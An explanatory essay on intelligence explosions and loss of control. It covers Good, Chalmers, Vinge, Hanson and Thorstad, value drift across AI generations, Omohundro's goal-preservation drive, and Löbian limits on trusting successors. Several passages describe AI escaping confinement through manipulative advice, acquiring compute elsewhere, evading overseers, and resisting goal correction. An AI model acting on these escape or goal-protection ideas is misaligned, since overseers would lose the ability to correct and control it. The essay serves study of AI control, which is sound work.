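# Losing control to more capable successors, and whether it differs from ordinary generational change

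## What it means for one generation to lose control to the next

An intelligence explosion is a run of improvement in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and people have argued ever since about who would be in charge during such a run. In the usual picture, the staff of a laboratory build a machine that is better than they are at designing AI systems. According to the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about this outcome, that machine then improves its own intelligence faster than people could, and each improvement makes it better at the next. After a few rounds, the staff have a machine that none of them designed.

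A critic compares the same laboratory to a family. Parents have always raised children who grow stronger than they are, believe things their parents would hate, and go on to raise children of their own. No generation has ever controlled its great-grandchildren, so the critic asks why it should matter that these great-grandchildren are machines, or that they arrive next month.

The *initiators* are the people or organisations that build the first machine in a line of descent. The *successor population* is whoever comes to hold most of the power that an earlier population held, whether people or machines. *Adjacent generations* are next to each other in a line of descent and usually overlap in time. A company may adjust a model, copy it, or train a smaller one to imitate it, so somebody has to decide which of the results, if any, counts as a successor. *A Structural Framework for Succession*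 (2026) points out that long practice usually hides the question of who continues whom for people and institutions, while for machines it has to be asked explicitly. A line can also split or die out.

### Three claims

The *first-step claim* is that those who start an intelligence explosion lose control of it once the first machine begins designing its successor, so they must build whatever they want from the later machines into the first. Muehlhauser's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* comes close to this when it discusses a proposal to give an AI the right goals before it improves itself beyond human capacity to control it. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Intelligence explosion*, the philosopher David Chalmers also concludes that people must build the correct values into the initial AIs.

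The *continuity view* is that conflict with more capable machines is ordinary conflict between generations. Older people have always had to share the world with younger people who were stronger and wanted different things. The economist Robin Hanson defends this view in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), a reply to Chalmers.

The *acceleration claim* is that rapid capability change only speeds up a loss of control that was already under way. Change gets faster while lifespans stay the same or lengthen, so people live through more of it. Hanson also makes this case in his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a chapter by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon.

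Hanson holds both the continuity view and the acceleration claim, but a reader can accept one without the other. Someone might agree that people were losing control of the future long before computers, and still think that losing it quickly will wreck the arrangements that made losing it slowly bearable.

### Three senses of control

People in this dispute use "control" to mean at least three things. *Intervention* is being able to stop or redirect what the successors are doing. *Value-setting* is settling in advance what the successors will want, so that nobody needs to intervene. *Security* is keeping one's own life and property no matter who is in charge.

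A baker signs her shop over to her daughter and retires on a pension to a flat she owns. She has lost intervention, because she can no longer set prices or fire anyone, but the flat and the pension give her security. She also keeps value-setting, because the daughter bakes the same bread and gives the same credit to customers who are short of money, as her mother brought her up to do. If the daughter later turns the shop into a betting office, the mother loses value-setting too but keeps her security.

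The critic's claim that parents have always lost control is true of intervention, half true of value-setting, and mostly false of security, at least where courts work and pensions are paid. Believers in the first-step claim accept that children outgrow their parents' control. They worry that once intervention is gone, everything depends on value-setting, and that if value-setting fails, security will fail too. Hanson thinks security also has independent supports. Much of the disagreement is about whether the old can stay safe among successors whose actions they can't stop and whose values they can't shape.

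The standard definition in AI policy doesn't help with that. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes loss of control as a scenario in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This definition covers little beyond intervention. If "AI systems" is replaced with "grown children", it fits almost every family, which was the critic's point. The report separates active loss, where AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from passive loss, where people delegate decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. Neither category covers what happens to the people afterward.

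In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers on the subject rarely define control before discussing its loss. They define it by what someone can get done, with or without power over any machine. Being in control, on their definition, means setting goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and then reliably achieving them. They shorten this to the ability to "set and get goals", where a goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states.

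Control requires four things. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and replace them when they fail. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Their means must have enough capacity to handle the disturbances that arise, which the cybernetician Ross Ashby called requisite variety (a heating system too weak for a blizzard lacks it). And the goals of any subordinates must align well enough with the goals above them. The last two requirements are in tension, because a more capable subordinate has more ways to depart from those goals, and tighter rules usually make it less useful. The laboratory with its new machine designer faces this tradeoff.

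Under this definition, control is always relative to a person and a goal. The captain of the *Titanic* lost his ship and his life, while some passengers lost their luggage and arrived late but still reached America alive. Humans can also lose control without any machine gaining it, since disruption alone can put a goal out of reach. Chin and colleagues mention an objection from Lee (2021) that people never had control and so cannot lose it. Under their framework, nobody has absolute control, but people can still lose the partial control they have.

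The definition fits only one of the three senses neatly. Intervention is the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, applied to the successors. Value-setting fits less well. A generation that moulds its heirs exactly as it wished and then dies has got what it wanted, but it can set no new goals, and Chin and colleagues class ceasing to exist among the most severe losses of control. Security fits even less well, because they exclude goals that come true without any action. A pensioner who is safe only because the young happen to be kind is therefore not in control, but she would be in control of that goal if a court would enforce her pension. Many people would settle for being safe, so security needs its own name.

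### One jump, or change that keeps getting faster

A *one-time jump* is a single large rise in capability between two adjacent generations, after which change returns to its earlier pace. In *continued acceleration*, no single step has to be large, but the time between steps keeps shrinking. Writers on both sides tend to call either one "fast" without distinguishing them.

A hypothetical example shows how people can be left far behind either by one large jump or by many ordinary steps within a lifetime. Suppose each generation is 20 percent more capable than the last and a new one arrives every 25 years. Someone with 50 years left to live sees two arrive, and the newest is 1.44 times as capable as her own. Now suppose one generation is instead 1,000 times as capable as its predecessor, and the 20 percent improvements then resume. Everyone from before the jump faces an enormous gap with nobody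 in between, but later generations are back in the ordinary situation. Finally, suppose there is no jump, but a new generation arrives every year. Each is still only 20 percent more capable than the last, but the same woman sees fifty arrive, and the newest is about 9,100 times as capable as her own (1.2 to the 50th power). If the interval keeps shrinking, the gap grows even faster.

A person ends up far behind the most capable generation alive whether capability rises in one jump or in many small steps. After a jump, no generation stands between her and the most capable one. In a chain of small steps, every generation has a neighbour of roughly its own strength, and Hanson's optimism in *When Is “Soon”?* rests on that. But this may not protect the person at the bottom of a chain of fifty small steps, because protection would have to pass down every link.

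The distinction also affects who has the problem. A single jump leaves only one generation behind, but if change keeps accelerating, the first machines will soon face the same problem with their own successors.

Hanson himself forecasts a burst of acceleration followed by a new and much faster steady pace, which doesn't exactly match either of these pictures. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical essay, quotes him as expecting a transition of roughly a decade, after which the world economy may double every few months instead of every fifteen years. At one doubling every three months, it would double sixty times in fifteen years. The past doesn't settle which picture to expect, because by Hanson's account most acceleration has come in the big transitions from primates to humans to farmers to industry.

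### Kind and degree

Hardly anyone denies that an intelligence explosion would be faster than ordinary generational turnover, but people disagree about whether greater speed could ever make it different in kind. A workable test is to look at the mechanisms that manage ordinary turnover, such as family affection, savings, courts, schooling and the need for experienced workers. A transition differs in kind if one of these mechanisms stops working, and only in degree if they all still work but less well. Inflation that cuts the value of a retired baker's pension by a third is a difference of degree, which would become a difference in kind if the payments stopped and no court would hear her case.

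A change in quantity alone can produce a difference in kind. Chin and colleagues recount that the *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four compartments ruptured, but the iceberg opened five. So the claim that a change "only speeds up" an old process needs an argument that the mechanisms that worked at the old speed will still work at the new one.

A difference in kind need not be a disaster, though. People can replace a mechanism that has failed, and someone in a coma, another case from Chin and colleagues, cannot set any goals but does not automatically come to harm. A difference of degree can also be severe. Courts that stay open can still work badly enough to ruin a great many pensioners.

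The test doesn't always give a clear answer, because a mechanism can fail partially. A pension that pays a tenth of what it should has arguably stopped working, but reasonable people will disagree about how far payments must fall before that is true. A mechanism can also fail for some people and work for others. The owners of an AI company might keep control of their machines while everyone else loses the means to get anything they want. Anyone applying the test therefore has to specify which mechanism they are judging and whom it is supposed to protect.

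### Five features to compare

Whether the old mechanisms still work depends mostly on how large the power gap is between one generation and the next, how long the two overlap, where the successors' values come from, how much the successors need the older generation, and how much chance there is to correct mistakes.

The *power gap* is one generation's capacity to get things done divided by that of an earlier generation alive at the same time. It matters because two sides can bargain only if each has something the other wants or fears. Chalmers, whom Hanson quotes, objects to the family comparison because the "enormous differences in power" between advanced AI and humans have no parallel between young and old.

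A long overlap between generations gives the older one more time to teach its successors and catch errors, but it also leaves the older generation exposed for longer to people or machines that may not wish it well. If the older generation dies before its successors take over, all it has at stake is whether its wishes are carried out.

Children get their values from genes, parents, schools and friends, while a machine gets its values from its training and from whoever or whatever designed it. *Value drift* is change in what successive generations want that earlier generations did not choose. It can happen among both humans and machines, but it may not have the same limits in both. The person who reposted Hanson's comment on a forum objected that a computer virus or a nuclear weapon design could also be called a "descendant", so someone has to argue that machines are like human descendants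 in the ways that matter. That seems right, and the source of their values is the most obvious way the two could differ.

One old hope is that the successors will need the older generation. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, examine this idea with a mathematical model in which AI systems either devote some resources to serving humans or put everything into copying themselves. Systems of the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so they can all fail at once, and humans help decide which to restore. A lineage that serves humans grows more slowly in normal times but recovers better after a crash, provided that humans pick out the helpful systems. Selection can then favour helpful systems even if they don't care about people.

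The effect disappears if restoration is all that humans have to offer and AI systems become good enough at restoring themselves relative to what humans can do. Selection then favours no helpfulness at all, even if humans choose perfectly. Within the model, this is a difference in kind, because the mechanism stops. Lo and Zhao also find that if AI systems cannot restore themselves, a shrinking human population causes the AI population to shrink too, and under the model's assumptions the AI cannot drive humans to extinction. Humans then have minimal security without having set anyone's values. If humans impose good behaviour through restrictions, it may erode once the restrictions end.

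Correcting mistakes takes time as well as power. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares this to a car's stopping distance, which includes the distance covered before the driver reacts. Even perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to press them. People likewise need time to notice a problem, understand it and respond before it grows. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes an earlier threshold that is harder to see than the loss of control itself. Humanity crosses it when the time left before losing control becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. Most of the people Russell talks to think humanity has already crossed it.

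AI Impacts also lists replies to its own argument. It is unclear how much deliberate steering has ever contributed to the survival of civilisations, and AI may speed up the detection of dangers as well as the dangers themselves. People could have more room to correct mistakes in a fast transition with faster repairs than in a slow transition without repairs.

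## The claim that control ends when machines first design their successors

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good already expected an "explosion" once people put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one. His best-known version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which some later writers cite as Good (1966).

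Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concludes that people need never invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

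Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) and Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) both quote this passage but stop just before the proviso, which changes its meaning. The proviso implies that if the machine isn't docile, people still have to invent a way to control it, without its help. Good also thought that people could keep control of a machine that was already a better designer than they were. His method, asking the machine how to control it, is weak because anyone who follows the machine's advice must already trust it.

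Still, Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had even hoped for a single such machine under United Nations control, and guessed that it would all happen by 1978.

### Chalmers's premises

Good doesn't explain why a machine that designs better than people can also design something better than itself. Chalmers argues that it can because people designed the machine, and the machine can design something better than anything people can design. The same reasoning then applies to whatever it builds.

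Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises, all of which hold only if no "defeater" gets in the way:

1. People will build AI before long, by which he means within centuries.
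2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow within decades.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build AI. Chalmers calls a method of construction *extendible* if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because people have no easy way to improve it to produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain into software isn't obviously extendible either, since a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Most AI systems now come from machine learning, which supports this part of his argument.

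The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, the forty-ninth machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who designed the first. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, no machine is ever more than about 21 percent more intelligent than those people. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, although he suspects that the gains would grow.

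A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war and an energy shortage are two possible examples. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that a person or machine doesn't want to build the next machine, or stops others from building it. Good had already noticed in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement, and he suggested letting it enlarge itself instead.

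Some defeaters are also forms of control. If a government can still ban the next machine after AI+ exists, somebody can still intervene. But a government might choose not to. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to get it first.

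### From design to control

Neither Good nor Chalmers claims that control ends when machines first design their successors. The initiators design the first machine, which designs the second, which designs the third. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he wouldn't try to guess. Getting from these arguments to the claim that control ends at the first handover requires adding the assumption that only a machine's designer decides what it is like. The initiators would then decide what the first machine is like, but nothing about the later ones.

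People can control things they don't design. A town council that can't design a bridge can still choose between two engineers' plans, refuse to pay for either, or close the bridge after it opens. Similarly, the initiators could lose all ability to design the next machine and still decide whether anyone builds it. The first-step claim therefore also requires that the machines can go ahead without the initiators' permission, or that the initiators can't tell when to refuse permission.

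Few writers claim that control ends when machines first design their successors. The computer scientist Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect the machines to take control "at some stage", but the passage, quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), does not specify which stage. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* comes closer to the claim, describing an explosion that starts at a discrete point, a "point of no return", and leads to "perhaps uncontrollable" growth.

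The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge comes closest to making this claim. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he calls the change that follows greater-than-human intelligence "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Yet he later writes that "we are the initiators" and that people are free to set initial conditions that make the outcome less harmful.

### Two things "losing control" could mean

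Vinge's two statements are compatible because the claim that control ends at the first step can be read in two ways. It could mean either that the people who started the process can no longer intervene once the first machine begins designing its successor, or that the outcome no longer depends on what they did.

The intervention reading can be true while the influence reading is false, as with the retired baker whose daughter still runs the shop the way she was brought up to. Chalmers gives the example of people who value scientific progress and build a machine that shares this value, which then builds successors that share it too. Suppose that on the machine's first day, those people lose all power to stop it. A century later its successors may still be doing science, and would be doing something else if the first machine had valued something else. Chalmers warns that the value might not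 survive all the way to AI++, but losing the power to intervene does not rule out its survival.

Good reasoned this way in 1959. He thought machines would determine whether the explosion led to utopia or extermination, and concluded that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, likewise holds that an AI's goals alone determine whether its rise to great power is good or bad.

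The influence reading is true only if different starting points lead to the same outcome. Chalmers suggests that if Kant was right that some values are more rational than others, sufficiently intelligent machines might reject their predecessors' values. They might then converge on the same values, whatever values the first machine had. Chalmers himself leans toward Hume's view that a system of any intelligence can have any values. Competition could also erase the effect of the initiators' choices. Vinge argues that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competitors would favour machines without them.

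Even if the influence reading is false, the initiators may not get what they want. Vinge compares them to people who set off an avalanche and may not know which nudge is the right one. A laboratory could determine the whole future through a mistake in its first machine, and so have enormous influence without setting anyone's values in the way that matters to it.

### Would the run be fast enough?

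People lose the ability to intervene in machines' design of their successors if the process finishes before they can react, or if it needs nothing they can withhold. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the process would be that fast. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that their intelligence would then grow explosively.

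Growth has to be very fast to count as explosive. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and if it doubled every two years it would take twenty. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad wants extraordinary evidence for claims like this, because rapid growth often slows. World population growth, for example, slowed after a famous 1960 model had the population reaching infinity by 2026.

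Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find because people find the easy ones first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up only by spending far more on labour and equipment. He expects machines to have the same trouble because the remaining problems are harder for whoever works on them. Bottlenecks limit progress further. If a tenth of a process can't speed up, the whole process can get at most ten times faster.

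The record on chips can also support the opposite conclusion. Over forty-three years, research effort rose eighteenfold, which is a little over four doublings, while chip capacity, doubling every two years, doubled more than twenty-one times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of capacity. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, gives about the same figure for computing power per dollar.

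The argument that AI progress will accelerate allows for diminishing returns to research. It depends on whether doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. When AI does the research, a better result means more and better researchers, so each round can go faster than the last even though each discovery takes more effort. Chip research before 2014 lacked this loop because a faster chip didn't add engineers. For AI software, Davidson and colleagues report an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of cognitive effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Progress would slow at the bottom of that range and accelerate sharply at the top.

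Thorstad could fairly reply that none of this measures intelligence. Davidson and colleagues measure progress in effective compute, computing power adjusted for better software. They estimate that a thousandfold increase has produced one jump in capability the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They expect room for about four such jumps before software reaches its limits, and nobody knows whether those would take a machine as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.

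People could lose the ability to intervene long before AI++ arrives, because a machine doesn't have to be thousands of times more intelligent than its overseers to evade them. Thorstad's argument is strong against the rapid arrival of AI++ but much weaker against the intervention reading.

### What people would still hold

The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, shows how much control can depend on delay. As Yudkowsky tells it, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The team shut the reactor down after twenty-eight minutes. They had time because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had multiplied by 1.0006 each generation, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky offers this only as an illustration,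 and points out that uranium bricks don't try to push the control rod back out, as an AI might.

AI development has delays too. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, then chip design, then chip production. Each loop they add makes a different type of intelligence explosion possible. Their estimated odds of acceleration assume that neither regulation nor conflict interferes.

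| Type of explosion | Work that AI has taken over | Delay in the newest loop | Odds that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and other software research | About 3 months to train a leading model | About 50% | About 13 orders of magnitude |
| AI-technology | Software and chip research | Many months to bring better chips into use | About 75% | About 6 more |
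| Full-stack | Software, chip research and the whole industrial base for making chips | Years to build a chip factory | About 90% | About 5 more on Earth, and another 9 with all the sun's energy |

As long as an intelligence explosion stays in software, people still run the power stations, data centres and chip factories, so they control the electricity the machines need every day. However, they may not have time to use that control well. If each training run takes three months, a company board that meets quarterly could face a new generation of machines at every meeting, and improvements made after training take much less time. Cutting the power also works only if the machines are still where the initiators put them. In Yudkowsky's version of a fast explosion, the AI may buy or steal access to computers elsewhere.

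People have more time if the intelligence explosion needs better chips. Factories can start making a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that factories would need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. People still make those chips, and they are mostly not the people who would start the explosion. An American laboratory might lose control of its machines while factories and suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could still refuse to deliver.

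A full-stack explosion gives the most warning, because for years robots would still need people somewhere in mining, transport, construction or manufacturing. But once robots do all of that work, there are no workers to strike or suppliers to refuse, so this explosion also eventually leaves people with the least leverage. These delays could all shrink as AI improves the technology.

Initiators could also add delays. Chalmers proposes giving the first AI+ systems a strong aversion to creating further systems, so that people can study each generation before allowing the next. He calls this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and admits that it is far from foolproof. He also suggests keeping early systems in a virtual world. Vinge considers confinement hopeless. He imagines a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his captors and eventually comes up with "helpful advice" that happens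 to set him free. Chalmers agrees about AI++ but thinks people could confine AI and AI+ for at least an initial period. According to the first-step claim, people have already lost control by then.

### When people and machines design together

The first-step claim depends on there being a moment when machines take over design from people. Good's definition provides one by describing a single machine that is better than every human at every intellectual task. In practice, people and machines can share design work. Engineers were already using computer-aided design when Vinge wrote in 1993, and people still controlled their computers, so the claim would already be false if any help from a machine counted as the first step.

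Suppose instead that the first step comes only when machines do all the design work. People and machines would by then have designed many generations together, so the initiators would have shaped more than just the first machine. AI companies already divide research between people and models in this way.

Davidson and colleagues treat the change as a transition, which they measure by comparing how much progress would speed up with 1 percent more AI labour and with 1 percent more human labour. The transition begins when the effect of AI labour passes a tenth of the effect of human labour and ends when it passes nine tenths, though they call these cut-offs arbitrary. It could take from months to decades, and over that time progress could become twice as fast or a hundred times as fast.

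*The intelligence explosion revisited* also argues for a long transition. Its reason is that people differ more in "techne", the ability to solve problems with tools and other means, than in intelligence. Machines would therefore overtake the least able people well before the most able, and human organisations could control AI in the meantime. That is plausible while machines are catching up with people, but it is less reassuring about the period after they have overtaken everyone.

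How much people add to the speed of research is also a poor guide to whether they can stop it. In many countries, nobody can sell a house without a notary's signature, even though the notary adds nothing to the house. An engineer may do half the work on a new model and have no say over whether the company releases it. On the intervention reading, control ends with the first design that people could not have refused, or would not have known to refuse.

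People may not recognise a loss of control when it happens. Vinge expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers involved, who might think they were "just tweaking some parameters". Chalmers adds that a run of self-improvement could in principle start from a system well below human level. If reviewers approve designs they no longer understand, a company can pass the point where people could have intervened, even though a person still signs off on every design.

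## Whether the first machine's goals survive in its successors

Read as a claim about influence, the first-step claim is false if the initiators' choices still matter many machines later. Two small models show that this depends on how many machines are in the line and what happens to mistakes along the way.

In the first model, each machine keeps 99 percent of what its predecessor had kept of the original intentions, and nothing lost is recovered. After 10 steps, 90 percent is left. Half is left after 69 steps, about 37 percent after 100 (0.99 to the 100th power), and less than 0.01 percent after 1,000. To keep 90 percent through 100 steps, each machine would have to keep about 99.9 percent.

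In the second model, each step adds one unit of error, so 100 steps add 100 units if nobody corrects anything. If each machine also halves the error it inherits before adding its own unit, the total is 1 after the first step, then 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and it never exceeds 2, however many steps there are. Even removing only a tenth of the inherited error at each step caps the total at 10 units. In general, the cap is the new error per step divided by the share of inherited error that each step removes. But there is no cap if the new errors keep growing. If each machine's new error is 10 percent larger than the last machine's, the total reaches about 23,000 units by the hundredth step despite the halving.

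Both models wrongly treat values as a single quantity. A machine could keep 99 percent of what people wanted and lose the rule against killing them. Errors can also partly cancel, since 100 steps of one unit each in random directions typically end about 10 units from the start.

The number of generations matters here, and elapsed time is a poor guide to it. Chalmers imagines a machine that takes two years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. If every later machine does the same at its own speed, each generation takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations would then arrive within four years, all but the first ten of them in the last day and a half. As Chalmers says, physics rules out infinitely many generations, but the hundredth machine could still arrive very soon after the tenth.

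### What correction would require

Suppose the retired baker's family hands down a recipe for rye bread. If each daughter learns by watching her mother, small changes pile up, because nobody compares the bread with anything older than the last generation's. If the first baker's handwritten recipe is still in a drawer, a great-granddaughter can bring her bread back towards it. But she has to read the handwriting, notice that her own bread differs, and prefer the old bread to the bread she grew up on.

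A machine would also need a record of the original intentions and a way to read its own goals. The record is easy if somebody wrote the intentions down, but reading the goals is harder. The legal scholar Peter Salib points out in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that the goals a system picks up in training are spread across billions of parameters, and that nobody knows how to find them there.

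It is even harder to see why a successor whose values had drifted would want to restore the earlier ones. In a forum post based on the same paper, Salib argues that it would want to preserve the goals it now had. Greater intelligence wouldn't give it a reason to change back, either. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that an AI would probably change itself if it could, but denies that it would change in ways people would like. It compares such an AI to a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined.

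The halving in the second model therefore requires a machine that cares more about the first machine's goals, or its makers' intentions, than about its own goals. People could try to build in that priority, though whether they have any right to fix their successors' values is a separate question. Otherwise, someone outside the line of machines has to make the corrections, which again requires people who can still intervene.

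### Why a machine would protect its goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) makes a well-known argument that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies without being told to, unless somebody counteracts them. These include improving themselves and, in almost all systems, protecting their goals from modification.

Suppose a machine always does whatever it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. It will reject a change that would make it pursue staples instead, because it predicts that the change would lead to fewer paperclips. It also judges every possible successor by its present goals, so it will usually reject a design with different ones.

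Omohundro allows that some exceptional systems would want to change their goals. A machine with rivals could also have reasons, which a lone machine would not, to build a successor with different goals. Two machines might build a successor together and compromise between their goals, or one might accept payment or give in to a threat to build a machine that serves somebody else.

Applied to the two models, Omohundro's argument implies fewer new errors but less correction of inherited ones. A machine that protects its goals will try hard to pass on all of them, so the 99 percent passed on might become 99.99. But it will also protect any mistakes its makers put in those goals, and resist the correction that would cap the total error. This is what the initiators would want if the first machine's goals are right, but it preserves any errors if they are slightly wrong. In both cases the initiators'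 work still matters a great deal, which counts against the influence reading.

### Why a machine can't simply trust its twin

A machine that wants to pass on its goals may fail to do so. The ideal safeguard Chalmers considers is a proof that the first machine has certain values and that its successors will keep them. With such a proof at each step, the first model's 99 percent would become 100.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, looked for an agent that approves the construction of a very similar agent, which approves another, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Their agent acts only when it has a proof that the action will achieve its goal, or at least not harm that goal.

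Suppose this agent, the parent, considers building a child with the same goal, axioms and strict rule. The parent knows that the child will act only after proving that the action serves the goal. To conclude that the child's actions really will serve the goal, the parent has to assume that whatever its own system can prove is true. A theorem by the mathematician Martin Löb rules this out. In any consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, the statement "if there is a proof of X, then X is true" has a proof only when X already has one.

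The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. For any claim X, let L be the sentence "if there is a proof of L, then X is true".

1. Suppose there is a proof of L. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that a proof of L exists. Combining this with L itself gives a proof of X. So a proof of L guarantees a proof of X.
2. Now suppose the system trusts itself about X, so that a proof of X guarantees that X is true. Then a proof of L guarantees that X is true.
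3. But that is just what L states. The system has therefore proved L.
4. There is now a proof of L, so by step 2, X is true.

By Löb's theorem, a formal system that proves that everything it proves is true can prove any statement, including "this successor is safe" and "0 equals 1", so its proofs are no evidence of truth. A version of the theorem also holds for reasoners with limited memory and time, so real computers aren't exempt because they are finite.

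The parent can still check any proof the child shows it, but it can't guarantee in advance that proofs it hasn't seen are sound. The unseen proofs are the ones that matter, because a parent that could work out all the child's decisions beforehand would gain little by building a cleverer child. In a paper announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this reasoning about more intelligent versions of oneself Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge.

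The parent could avoid this problem by giving its child a weaker proof system than its own, but each generation would then be worse at mathematics than the last, the reverse of an intelligence explosion. A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is consistent, so the parent can trust the child, which can trust a still weaker grandchild. This can continue for only finitely many generations, even if the first system starts infinitely high on the scale of strength. The hydra game shows the kind of mathematics that is lost. In this game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones. Ordinary arithmetic can prove that the player always wins against a hydra of any particular height, but it can't prove this for all heights at once. A stronger system that assumes whatever arithmetic proves is true can.

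The theorem shows that the parent can't prove its child will always act correctly, even if the child is a perfect copy that always does. An agent that acts only on proof will therefore refuse to build any successor as capable as itself. The theorem doesn't show that the child's goals will differ from the parent's.

### What later work repaired

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical ways around the obstacle. One uses an endless chain of systems, each of which trusts the next on a condition that it can verify in each individual case but can't prove in general. However, the first system in the chain concludes that standard set theory contains a contradiction, which hardly any mathematician believes.

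In the other, the agent's logic includes an unknown number, and the agent trusts a proof only as long as the number is above zero. The number drops by one with each generation. People outside the system can see that the number may be as large as they like, so the trust need never run out, but the agent can't see this. It is unclear what the number would mean to a real agent.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, instead added to arithmetic a notion of what one may assert, and gave up the rule that every statement is either assertible or not. The resulting systems can in effect verify their own soundness, and he applied them to a machine considering changes to its own code. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the problem extends well beyond self-modifying AI. Most models of agents in economics, computer science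 and philosophy rest on the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent once an agent can reason about its own reasoning in this way. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency.

All these repairs concern proof, which may be the wrong standard. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that any proof about the outside world rests on arbitrary assumptions about how likely various observations are. On that view, a proof that a successor will treat people well is no more reliable than a statistical estimate. If so, Chalmers's ideal is less attractive, but the Löbian obstacle also matters less, because an agent that accepts a high probability of success doesn't need to prove that its own proofs are sound.

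Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to reasoning with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch the first results that build on this. They define trust to mean that one agent, given the chance, would not prefer to modify the other. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance.

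The simplest theorem from Demski and colleagues concerns an agent that picks its whole plan of action at once. Suppose results depend only on how the agent behaves, not on how it thinks. Then every plan that includes rewriting itself has the same value as another plan with the same outward behaviour and no rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. As they say, this isn't very satisfying, because an agent that has settled everything at once has no later self whose judgement it needs to trust.

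An agent that decides one thing at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose it must press a green or red button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too, and gets $5 instead of $10. The theorem for this kind of agent has to assume that such failures don't occur, which Demski and colleagues call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". They also say that results of this sort are far from giving practical advice.

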